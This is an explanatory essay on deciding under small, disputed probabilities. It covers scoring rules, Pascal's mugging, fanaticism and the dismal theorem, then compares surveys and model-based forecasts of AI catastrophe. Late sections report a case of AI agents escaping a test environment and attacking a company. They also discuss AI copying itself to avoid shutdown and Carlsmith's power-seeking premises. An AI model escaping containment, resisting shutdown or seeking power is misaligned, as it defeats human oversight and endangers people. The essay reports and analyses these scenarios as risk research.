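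Checking those distributions is harder than asking for them. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) report a proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably detect a forecast with the wrong tail, because such a forecast can score almost exactly as well as the true distribution. The proof also covers combinations of scoring rules. They instead check separately whether events pass a high threshold as often as forecast, and whether those that do are as severe as forecast. They tried this on European rainfall, which has long records, but there would be very few cases to check for pandemics that kill millions.

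### An AI model draws level with superforecasters

In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The test asks AI systems and people about future events, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training. The result is good evidence that AI can now make useful forecasts about ordinary questions, at far lower cost than a team of skilled people.

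ForecastBench does not measure whether AI models can judge rare catastrophes, so their results on it are not evidence that they can. Paleka and colleagues examined 6,402 questions from an early version of the benchmark. About half came from a database of armed conflicts and mostly asked whether violence in a particular place would increase. Hundreds more were about share prices. Nearly a third came from prediction markets and other forecasting sites, where a model could copy the crowd's estimate.

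ForecastBench ranks forecasters by a form of the Brier score, which would hide differences in skill on rare events even if the test included more of them. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 toss-up questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups gets an average score of 0.125. Another who knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events, but does somewhat better than chance on the toss-ups, gets about 0.10 and ranks higher, since lower scores are better. If the rare events had a 0.1% chance, even perfect foresight would improve the score on those questions by only 0.001.

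*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), which introduced an earlier test for AI forecasters, warned that the usual measures penalize forecasters too little for ignoring extreme risks. It also warned that people who see a low forecast may act as if there were no risk. An AI model's rank on ForecastBench is therefore not enough to support its estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe.

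AI models could still allow better tests, because they can answer thousands of questions. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.1% to each of 1,000 unlikely events and another gives 1%. About one event should happen if the first model is right, and about ten if the second is. A judge who preferred the second model whenever at least four events happened, and the first otherwise, would choose correctly about 98% of the time. This assumes the events are independent, but a single shock such as the COVID-19 pandemic can change the answers to hundreds of questions at once.

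## How should a decision be made when a small probability is disputed?

Showing who was right about a rare disaster can take decades of scored forecasts, and officials usually have to decide long before then. But people who disagree about the disaster's probability can often still agree about what to do.

### The break-even test

Under the cost-loss rule, a measure that costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk of a loss L is worthwhile when

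p > C / (r × L)

A disagreement about a probability matters to the decision only if the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, where a measure's expected benefit equals its cost. Suppose a measure costs C and would halve the risk of losing 1,000C. The break-even probability is C / (0.5 × 1,000C), or 0.2%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.4% and someone who puts it at 3% should both support the measure, so they don't need to settle on a number. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should oppose the measure.

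In March 1976, the experts advising on swine flu privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%. On the earlier assumptions, vaccination would cost $135 million and prevent 17,000 deaths if a pandemic came. If preventing a death was worth $1.7 million (about $10 million today), the break-even probability was

$135 million / (17,000 × $1.7 million) ≈ 0.5%

so even the least worried experts had reason to support the programme. After the southern hemisphere's quiet winter, the same two estimates would have dropped to 0.2% and 2.4%. These are on opposite sides of 0.5%, so by October the disagreement mattered.

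People can also agree on the probability but disagree about r or L. If the measure in the first example removed only 5% of the risk, its break-even point would be 2% instead of 0.2%.

When the estimates do straddle the break-even point, an official can weight each by how far she trusts it. Suppose she thinks there is a 95% chance that the person who says 0.1% is right and a 5% chance that the person who says 3% is right. Her own probability is then

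0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 3% ≈ 0.245%

which is still above 0.2%, so she should act. A small chance that the more worried person is right can decide the matter. This is often sensible, but it gives an advantage to whoever makes the most extreme claim.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) imagines someone exploiting this advantage. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has magical powers and will keep any promise he makes. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal would give up the equivalent of one happy day for an expected gain of 100. He always maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

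Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in a 2007 blog post. The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven justifies believing in God. But everything in the mugger's offer is finite, so the strange mathematics of infinity can't explain the result.

*Counting on numbers* (Baumann, 2009) replies to Pascal's mugger that bigger promises deserve less belief. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. But Pascal has already conceded a fixed chance that the mugger can deliver any reward at all. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) points out that the mugger can then always increase the reward until the deal looks good.

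Most warnings of disaster are not like this. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, criticises people who put a risk at 1 in 1,000 and conclude that working on it would mean falling for Pascal's wager. A lower probability makes the work proportionally less valuable, but doesn't justify dismissing it. Lewis suggests one in a million as a very conservative boundary for treating a probability as Pascalian, because people routinely take precautions against risks of that size.

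### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Besides the mugging, he uses the St Petersburg game, in which a casino flips a coin until it lands heads and pays $2^n if that takes n flips. Each possible number of flips adds one dollar to the expected prize:

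(1/2) × $2 + (1/4) × $4 + (1/8) × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The expected winnings are infinite, so someone who maximised them would pay all their money to play, even though half of all games pay only $2 and they would almost certainly end up poor.

The difficulty is choosing the cut-off. Kosonen lists three proposals.

| Who | Ignore probabilities below | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Reasonable people ignore the chance that a 56-year-old man will die within a day |
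| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | It is the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying in a day |
| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | He is willing to ignore the chance of 50 tails in a row |

An official using either of the first two cut-offs would ignore a 1 in 50 million chance of a particle collider destroying the Earth. If she used Monton's, she would take it seriously, along with nearly every other risk anyone has warned about. Monton thinks each person may choose a cut-off, within reason. Kosonen finds this less convincing for moral questions, where people ask which option is better for everyone.

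Whether a risk falls below a cut-off also depends on how people group risks. A 1% chance of disaster per century is only 1 in 5.2 billion per minute, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, so someone who considered each minute separately could ignore the danger for the whole century. The same problem arises with everyday precautions. A rough estimate on the forum's page for *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the chance that a car hits someone who crosses a road without looking at about 8 in a million. Under Buffon's cut-off, a person could ignore that risk at every crossing, but someone who crossed one road a day this way for 70 years would have about an 18% chance of being hit.

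A natural solution is to judge whole policies instead of single acts. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests treating the decision to wear a seat belt on one journey as part of a general commitment that reduces a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100. But someone still has to decide which acts to group together. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen imagines several defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping an approaching asteroid. They would probably stop it if they were all used, but none will be used if every operator ignores a tiny chance of making a difference.

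Kosonen also considers ranking outcomes from best to worst and ignoring only the most extreme ones at each end. This avoids the grouping problem. But a trader could lead someone who followed this rule through a series of exchanges that left that person paying for something they could have kept for free.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a chance, however tiny, of a large enough good is better than a modest good for certain. Maximising expected value leads to this view if value has no upper limit. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that even people who reject maximising expected value should accept fanaticism.

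One of his arguments begins with saving one life for certain. Most people would prefer a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives. They should then accept lowering that chance by another one part in a million to save vastly more people, and so on. After about 14 million such exchanges, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If every exchange was an improvement, this last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

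Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to refuse an exchange at some point, however many more lives it would save. Wilkinson admits that some readers will consider this a minor drawback, but he argues that they also have to let remote events affect their choices. For example, if the total value of the world has an upper limit, saving people today might be worth less the more people lived happily in ancient Egypt.

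Monton objects that maximising expected value works well only over many repetitions, and nobody lives long enough for that. Wilkinson replies that how the world goes depends on countless people's choices, so fanatical choices will pay off eventually if enough people make them. This is a good reply for a 1 in 10,000 chance that thousands of officials face. For a chance of 1 in 10^100, which Wilkinson also discusses, all the choices in human history would not be nearly enough. (He suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers.)

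He also distrusts the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

Beckstead and Thomas (2021) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory must accept one of three unattractive results. It must recommend taking arbitrarily long odds for a big enough prize, or recommend giving up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. But people who disagree about whether a risk is 0.1% or 3% do not need to settle this, since both figures are above even Buffon's cut-off of 0.01%.

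### The dismal theorem

The mugger had to invent his enormous stakes, but the economist Martin Weitzman argued that ordinary scientific uncertainty could lead to a similar problem. He called this argument the dismal theorem and presented it in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

Estimates of the tail, the range of extreme outcomes, are uncertain. Suppose a forecaster expects 3°C of warming and describes her uncertainty with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 1.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is then about 1 in 650,000. But she has estimated the standard deviation from limited data. If there is a 10% chance that the true value is 4.5°C, the overall chance of more than 10°C rises to about 0.6%, nearly 4,000 times as high. Past data contain no such extremes, so they cannot rule out even wider curves. Allowing for all of these curves produces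 a fat tail, in which the probability falls more slowly than exponentially as warming increases.

Economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer someone is. In many standard models, the harm grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero.

Weitzman then multiplies the probabilities by the harms. Suppose each further step into the tail is half as likely as the one before but three times as harmful. Each step then adds 1.5 times as much to the expected loss as the previous one, so the total grows without limit. With a thin tail, the probabilities eventually fall faster than the harm rises, and the total is finite. If the expected loss is infinite, any measure that reduces it appears worth any price, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no useful answer.

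Weitzman avoided recommending unlimited spending by putting a ceiling on the harm, based on how much people would give up to reduce the risk of losing civilisation. But the recommended spending depends heavily on that ceiling, which nobody can measure well. With thin tails, an analyst can leave out the most extreme cases and get nearly the same answer.

Weitzman illustrated the problem with a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming in about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, which he called "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Both estimates now look too high. From 22 studies, he estimated a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 7°C of warming, not counting the effect of gases that the warming itself might release. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause between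 2°C and 5°C of warming.

William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. The tail must be fat enough, and the harm must rise steeply enough. If losing everything would be terrible but only finitely bad, the expected loss is finite and the break-even test works again. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the mathematics. The argument about the spread does not require an infinite expected loss. A forecaster who is unsure how wide her curve should be ought to give extreme outcomes a higher probability than her best single curve does.

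### Precautions with risks of their own

Governments have often applied the precautionary principle to uncertain risks. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, they agreed not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is compatible with the break-even test, since acting on a 0.4% risk doesn't require certainty. Stronger versions require people to show that a potentially harmful activity is safe before they begin it.

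The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because precautions also carry risks. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated in 2019 that people used less heating as a result, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident.

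An analyst can count such risks against a measure. If vaccinating the whole country against swine flu would have killed about 100 people, the break-even probability of a pandemic rises from 0.5% to about 1%. Sunstein's objection is therefore a reason to count the harms of both acting and not acting, not a reason to do nothing. He accepted a narrower principle, that when nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, it can make sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case.

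### Deciding without an agreed number

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities as one of four main challenges to the standard theory. An official may believe that a risk is somewhere between 0.2% and 2.4% and have no good reason to pick one number in that range. She can still look for a measure that works fairly well across the whole range.

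In October 1976, the government could have stockpiled the vaccine and used it only if swine flu reappeared. Suppose this would have cost $100 million and prevented 12,000 deaths in a pandemic instead of 17,000, because vaccinations would have started later. The table shows the average number of lives each policy would save, after subtracting deaths from side effects and one life for every $1.7 million spent.

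| Policy | If the chance of a pandemic is 0.2% | If it is 2.4% | Most it could fall short of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 229 |
| Stockpile | −35 | 227 | 35 |
| Vaccinate everyone now | −145 | 229 | 145 |

Stockpiling is never the best policy in the table, but it never falls far short of the best. Choosing the policy whose worst possible shortfall is smallest is called minimax regret. This rule doesn't require a single probability, but somebody still has to set the range of probabilities. If the range included 20% because a credible expert still held that estimate, stockpiling could fall short by about 900 lives, and vaccinating everyone would be the minimax regret choice.

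The stockpile does well because it delays the most expensive step until there is more evidence. England's Environment Agency takes a similar approach to London's flood defences because nobody knows how fast the sea will rise this century. Under its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, the agency maintains and raises the existing defences while monitoring indicators such as sea level. It intends to decide by 2040 how to upgrade or replace the Thames Barrier, and can bring the work forward if the sea rises faster than expected.

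A staged response needs an indicator that changes early enough to act on. Sea level gives years of warning, but a new barrier takes many years to plan and build, so the agency has to act well before the old one becomes inadequate. Flu may give too little warning, as Sencer's staff feared in 1976, and an attacker may give none.

Sometimes an official can pay for better evidence before committing. For the earlier measure with a break-even point of 0.2%, suppose the 0.1% and 3% estimates are equally likely to be right. Without more evidence she should act, since the average of the two is 1.55%. If 0.1% is right, the measure costs C and prevents an expected loss of only 0.5C, so she wastes 0.5C. A study that showed for certain which estimate was right would save her this waste half the time, so it is worth up to 0.25C, or a quarter of the cost of the measure. A study that could not bring her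 estimate below 0.2% would be worth nothing for this decision, because she would act whatever it found.

Astronomers had a much stronger case for waiting for more evidence about the asteroid 2024 YR4. NASA's 2022 test of deflecting an asteroid had cost about $325 million, while a few more nights of telescope observations cost very little. Within a week, those observations had all but ruled out an impact on Earth. Waiting carried little risk because the possible impact was almost eight years away. If the danger had remained when the asteroid faded from view, waiting until it could be observed well again in 2028 would have left only about four years to build a spacecraft and get it to the asteroid.

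## What do forecasters say about AI catastrophe, and how were they asked?

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe often differ so much that the same precaution would be worth taking under some and not under others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. By the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the eleven sceptics and 20% among the eleven participants who were concerned about AI. Estimates in other studies range from below 0.1% to above 60%. Some of these forecasters really do disagree, but many were answering different questions.

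### The death of a tenth of humanity

The institute has asked three sets of forecasters nearly the same question about the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe, meaning that over a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

The first set of forecasters took part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results Karger and colleagues published in 2025. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, biology, nuclear war and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then worked in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally considered another team's arguments. The organisers could reward accuracy on questions with a near deadline. For questions about 2100, they instead rewarded people who correctly predicted other participants' answers. They also offered prizes for good arguments.

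The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.1%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

The second set comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's paper, also gives conditional forecasts, which assume something else happens first. If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers (slow progress), the three figures fall to 0.08%, 1% and 2%. If AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks (rapid progress), they rise to 1%, 5% and 10%.

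The three estimates for 2050 fit together reasonably well. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, an expert who held all three would have to give rapid progress a 25% chance:

0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%

This is a rough check, because the panel also has a scenario for moderate progress, and median probabilities from many people need not add up to 100% as one person's should. In 2025 the institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. That looks like good agreement, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had not asked the experts for that probability. It had asked them to estimate what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect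 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute then corrected its wording.

The conditional forecasts also don't show that slowing AI progress would reduce the risk fivefold. Progress might be slow because governments had regulated AI strictly, and the regulation could lower the risk in other ways. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

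The experts also disagreed about what counts as caused by AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of global catastrophe this century to AI. Those who gave AI a larger share thought it was becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate risks. Two experts could therefore expect the same pandemic, started by someone who had used AI to design a virus, but disagree about whether to count it as caused by AI.

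The third set of forecasters is AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) takes the median forecast of four leading models, each of which searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that on 10 September the median was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. When the institute had each model assume faster progress over the next six months than the model had forecast, the 2030 estimate was 1.42 times as high.

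The models' individual estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 5, to 7.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models must have given between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5 was slightly below the human experts' 2%, and the other three models were well above it. The models' estimates are not independent of human forecasts, since a model that searches the web can easily find them.

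### Extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers a broader question, which is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline, and an outcome could count even if nobody died.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest answers, collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the question was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

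In the previous survey, in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The median then doubled to 10%, but opinion may have changed much less. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering at least 10% passes one half. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues found that this share was between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording. In 2024 it was 51% across three wordings combined. The mean rose by about two percentage points, which is probably a better guide to how much opinion changed.

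One version of the 2023 question asked only about catastrophes resulting from humans being unable to control AI. The researchers who received it gave a median of 10%, twice the median for the general question, even though the general question includes those catastrophes and others. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine, as it did when psychologists asked people about causes of death.

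Wording had a greater effect on the dates in the 2024 survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but the same chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects, along with how participants are selected, among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

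The effect of selection can be even larger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the audience gave an average of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% from AI researchers who were asked nearly the same question in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, but the organisers had also changed the wording slightly, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and asked more than two years later.

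Well-known individuals are no more representative. The non-profit Palisade Research recently published interviews with twelve current or former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff were over-represented.

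AI Impacts has a better sample, but researchers who care about the future of AI may have been more willing to reply, and staff of the leading companies are probably under-represented because their employers now publish less. Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with a median of 10%, because a researcher can believe there is a 10% chance of extinction at some unknown date and still worry more about the misinformation she sees every day.

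### Asking 241 language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question, without giving them web access. The models' median answer was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers in 2023.

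The models' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent witnesses would be, because the models learned from much of the same text. That text may include the survey and its results, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. American intelligence agencies overlooked a similar lack of independence in Curveball's reports on Iraq.

A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, averaging n models is only as good as averaging this many independent forecasters of equal skill:

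n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 241 models provide about as much information as two independent ones. Even at a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much as about ten. Nobody knows the true correlation for this question, and close agreement among the models doesn't rule out a bias they all share, because that bias would leave their answers just as close together.

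The study is good evidence of what people are likely to hear if they ask a chatbot about the risk. As Kauk points out, they may think there is a consensus when human experts have none. The more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Perhaps more capable models estimate the risk more accurately, or perhaps they are just better at reproducing what experts have written. Kauk suggests testing this by training models without the published estimates and asking them again.

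### Fifty deaths or a million

The 2026 expert panel also estimated the chance of a disaster far smaller than one that kills a tenth of humanity, an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected AI to introduce errors into critical infrastructure or to be used in cyberattacks.

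Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used "catastrophic" for a harm between these extremes. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts came from 37 countries and included academics, company staff and government advisers. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if nobody took new precautions. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average was 21.5%. With practical precautions in place, the average was still above 10% for five risks.

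These figures are much higher than the expert panel's 0.3% by 2030, but they also cover smaller disasters. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion (as Hurricane Katrina did), or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The panel's question about smaller disasters used the same financial threshold, and its experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031. Multiplying this by their 62% gives about 16% by 2031, which is much closer to the Delphi results.

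Nobody should add up the 24 risks. If they were independent, with 18 at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be

1 − 0.90^18 × 0.95^6 ≈ 89%

The risk categories overlap heavily. AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to their definitions could move some risks across the 10% line, and that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

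### How much of the difference is disagreement?

The table gives medians for every study except the Delphi study, which reported means.

| Study | Who answered | What AI would cause | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists / superforecasters | Death of 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12% / 2.1% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists / superforecasters | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% / 0.38% |
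| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 concerned / 11 sceptics | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | 20% / 0.12% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No deadline | 10% |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 experts | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Late 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |
| Expert panel, May to June 2026 | AI experts | Death of 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
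| Expert panel, May to June 2026 | AI experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Model ensemble, September 2026 | Four AI models | Death of 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
| Kauk, November 2026 | 241 AI models | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No deadline | 10% |

The expert panel is the clearest example of how much estimates depend on the event and deadline in the question. In one survey, the experts gave one event a 2% chance by 2050 and another a 62% chance. Moving the deadline for the larger catastrophe from 2030 to 2100 raised their estimate about seventeenfold.

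The estimates differ less when they concern the same event and deadline. For the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, they run from 2.1% to 12.3%, a factor of about six. The date of the survey doesn't obviously explain the remaining differences. AI advanced greatly between 2022 and 2026, yet the expert panel's 5% is lower than the 12% that AI specialists gave in the tournament. The institute recruited the two groups separately, so the lower figure isn't evidence that experts have become less worried. Asking for odds instead of percentages might also have produced lower estimates, as it did with the public in 2022.

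People can also change a figure's meaning when they quote it. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI, but that was the specialists' median, about eight times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts its panel's 2% with a 25% chance of human extinction that it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But at an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei gave 25% as the chance of things going "really, really badly".

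### The disagreement that remains

In the adversarial collaboration, both groups answered the same question at the same time, and their estimates still differed by a factor of about 170. The institute had deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts.

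The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and talking. The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours, and their median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants put in a median of 31 hours, and their median estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Many people said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap between their estimates.

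Changing the definition of catastrophe narrowed the gap between the two groups considerably. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that lasted a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. AI could take control of the world and leave most people alive without meeting this definition. When the institute asked instead how likely it was that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group said 32% and the sceptics said 1%. The ratio between the groups' estimates fell from about 170 to 32.

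The groups came closest on the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The concerned group put it at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important mental work. But the concerned group expected that in about 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in about 2450. Forecasting Research Institute staff found that the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

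The tournament also failed to bring the two sides' views closer. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence by Bayes' rule. They think people looked for evidence that supported their existing views, and felt freer to do so on questions whose answers would come too late to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The pattern of forecasts is weaker evidence than the overestimates, because anyone who sincerely expected the danger to arrive after 2030 would forecast the same way.

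The collaboration also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds about 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics cared more about such demonstrations than about theoretical arguments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment attacked the company Hugging Face. This is evidence of the kind the sceptics asked for, although it does not settle the question about copying and avoiding shutdown.

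The institute expects one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Measuring the gap in percentage points can make a sceptic's change of mind look smaller than it is. Suppose that, after a demonstration of dangerous AI, the sceptic raised her estimate from 0.12% to 0.75% and the concerned participant raised his from 20% to 21%. The gap would grow slightly in percentage points, but his estimate would be 28 times hers, down from 170 times. Her new estimate might also be high enough to justify a precaution she had opposed.

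Most of the project's short-term questions will have answers in 2030. The institute can then see which group made better forecasts about AI over those seven years, but it has not decided how much that should count when judging the groups' forecasts for 2100.

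## Can the chance of an AI catastrophe be calculated?

In the adversarial collaboration, eight weeks of reading and argument hardly changed either side's estimate of the risk from AI. Engineers who disagreed about the space shuttle could at least break the question into parts and estimate each one. Several researchers have tried this with AI. Some of their estimates for the parts come from measurements, but most are still opinions.

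### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the claim that AI will seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | All premises so far |
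|---|---|---|
| People can build, at reasonable cost, powerful AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
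| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently losing power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. A small increase in each of the first five probabilities, by about 15% of its value (from 40% to 46%, for example), would have been enough to double his earlier estimate.

Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to the premises got overall chances of catastrophe from well below 1% to more than 70%. Splitting the question into premises showed which ones they disagreed about, but it did not lead them to agree.

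### Does splitting a claim make it look too unlikely?

Long chains produce small numbers even when every step seems likely. Six steps at 80% give

0.8^6 ≈ 26%

and six steps at 50% give

0.5^6 ≈ 1.6%

Someone who has no idea about any of the six steps and writes 50% for each ends up almost sure that the catastrophe won't happen.

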